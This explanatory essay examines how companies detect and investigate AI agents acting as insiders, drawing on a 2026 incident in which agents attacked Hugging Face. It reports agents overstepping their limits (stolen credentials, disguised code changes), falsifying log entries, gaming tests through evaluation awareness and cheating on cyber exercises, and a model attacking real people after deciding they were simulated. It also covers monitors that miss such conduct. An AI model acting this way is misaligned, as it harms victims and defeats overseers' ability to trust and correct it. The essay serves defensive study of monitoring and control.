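Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning text each agent wrote as it worked, which investigators of human insiders can't get. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the gaps seem to have come from system resets and transcripts that ended early. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests, so the coding firm needs to keep its logs where its agents can't reach them.

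The record before July was more reassuring. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by the research organisation METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent in the listed incidents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught them all, and detection depended mainly on whether anyone was doing it.

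Replay lets investigators test an AI agent's excuse by rerunning the incident, which isn't possible in a human case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt AISI's incident as a simulation and reran it. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

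Replay requires access to the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model and barred even its own researchers from using it, so Wijk and colleagues could read its transcripts but couldn't run it. This may have been sensible. The coding firm, which presumably rents its models, should find out whether its supplier will keep an old version available for investigations.

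Investigation also takes less human time, though the computing can be expensive. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many of those transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so ordinary coding tasks should cost far less to review.

Whether investigators have enough time depends on the speed of the attack. The security chiefs in Trellix's survey said that an insider incident takes about seven hours to detect on average, and eight more to respond to. The OpenAI agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July and had compromised much more of its infrastructure by early the next morning, so a 15-hour response would have come too late. At the coding firm, where ten tasks a day are sabotaged, a 15-hour response would allow about six more bad tasks, which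 is trivial compared with the number sabotaged over the months it may take to notice the pattern. The firm can also freeze a suspected agent and study it for as long as it likes.

### Reviewers that are related to the agents

Companies now often use one AI agent to monitor another's actions and reasoning text, a practice that UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls typical. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's tests indicate several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

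A reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of the same model had joined the attack. They found that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, the agent that disguised its change to Hugging Face's code had submitted it with stolen credentials, but the reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, but they doubted that they would have noticed.

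Using a reviewer model from another company should help, but it won't be fully independent. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several developers. UK AISI found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity exercises, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. UK AISI treats its counts of such cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some cases.

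The coding firm can measure how independent its reviewers are by giving two models the same planted flaws and counting how many flaws both miss. If each model misses 20 percent and their errors are unrelated, about 4 percent of the flaws should get past both. If 15 percent get past both, the second reviewer adds very little, and the firm should spend the money on human reviewers or a different kind of check.

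### Agents that recognise tests

AI models increasingly know when a suspicious opportunity is a test, whereas employees rarely do. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognizes a test may give the answer its testers expect.

Anthropic publishes a figure for evaluation awareness in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal state and score each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The share of transcripts that scored this high was 32 percent for Claude Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation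 awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and objects that the system card gives little information on whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The size of the error is easy to calculate under a simple assumption. If a model recognises a share r of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, then:

measured rate = (1 − r) × true rate

If the model recognised 43 percent of tests, testers would see 57 percent of the true rate, a tolerable error, but at 99 percent recognition they would see only 1 percent of it. The error would be worse if the model were best at recognising the tests that matter most, such as those that offer a tempting chance to do harm.

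Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the newer models were trained better or because they recognise tests better. The dispute is hard to settle because both explanations predict the same good behaviour in a test.

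A model can also behave worse because it believes a situation is a test. Mythos 5 attacked real people after persuading itself that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real.

An agent's ability to recognize when it is being tested undermines tests that offer it a chance to misbehave. The coding firm should use these tests only as a supplement and rely on flaws planted in stored records and random audits of finished work, which test recognition doesn't affect.

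### How companies monitor agents now

According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI runs fixed tests on its models, monitors them during training and when its own staff use them, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour.

Most of the figures for other companies come from surveys by firms that sell security products, and those firms benefit if buyers feel unprepared.

| Vendor | Who answered | Selected results |
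|---|---|---|
| Abnormal AI | Security professionals | About half keep baselines for AI agents and 76% for user sign-ins. Nearly half call their organisation "not at all effective" at baselines for agents. |
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs | 78% count agents and other machine identities as an insider risk. 52% have no working insider-risk strategy. |
| Arkose Labs | 300 business leaders | 26% are very confident that they could prove an agent caused an incident. |

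About 72 percent of Abnormal AI's respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, even though many had just rated their baselines for agents as useless. They may have been thinking of accounts used by older software, such as one that runs the same backup every night and is easy to model.

In Trellix's survey, 95 percent of companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. This figure includes incidents of any size, and Pogorelec notes that it doesn't show how many were serious. On average, respondents attributed 28 percent of their insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems and the rest to people. None of these percentages distinguishes an agent's mistakes from its deliberate acts.

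Arkose also reports that 97.7 percent of the agent sessions it judged legitimate on its customers' websites carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). Arkose itself decided which sessions were legitimate, but the figure agrees with other evidence that identity is the weakest part of current practice.

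No survey shows how much sabotage companies would catch. Chu reviewed 116 papers on the security of AI agents and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. Misconduct can also go unnoticed for a long time. In September 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues) traced unauthorised agent activity back to March or earlier, at least two months before any previously reported incident.

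### A new kind of insider, or an old access problem

Some security writers think the focus on rogue agents is misplaced. In the opinion article *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that an agent can harm only what somebody has given it access to, so the danger comes from the careless permissions that companies already had. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, applies this argument to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had switched off safety filters for the exercise, and the isolation was weaker than the test assumed. Lorica regards both as ordinary configuration decisions, and argues that a mediocre model with broad access can be more dangerous than a strong model with tightly restricted access.

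This is right about how much damage an agent can do. It also leads to familiar remedies that take little effort and work whether an agent is mistaken, reward hacking or scheming. For example, if the coding firm removes an agent's permission to edit the security log, the agent can't delete entries for any reason.

Access doesn't explain the agents' behaviour, though. An ordinary program with the same permissions would not have looked for another company's passwords. Human contractors might have, but it is hard to imagine more than 90 percent of 533 contractors joining a crime within hours of hearing about it. Researchers who studied the attack think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

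The access argument is weakest against slow sabotage, because a careful saboteur uses only the access that its work requires. An agent that writes permission checks has to be able to change them. The firm can limit which checks the agent may change, but it can't stop the agent from writing a bad one. Likewise, Siemens had hired its contractor to write the programs he sabotaged. In this respect an agent is like any other insider. But the firm's 2,000 agents all run on the same model, so the firm should vet, monitor and if necessary stop using the model as well as the individual agent.
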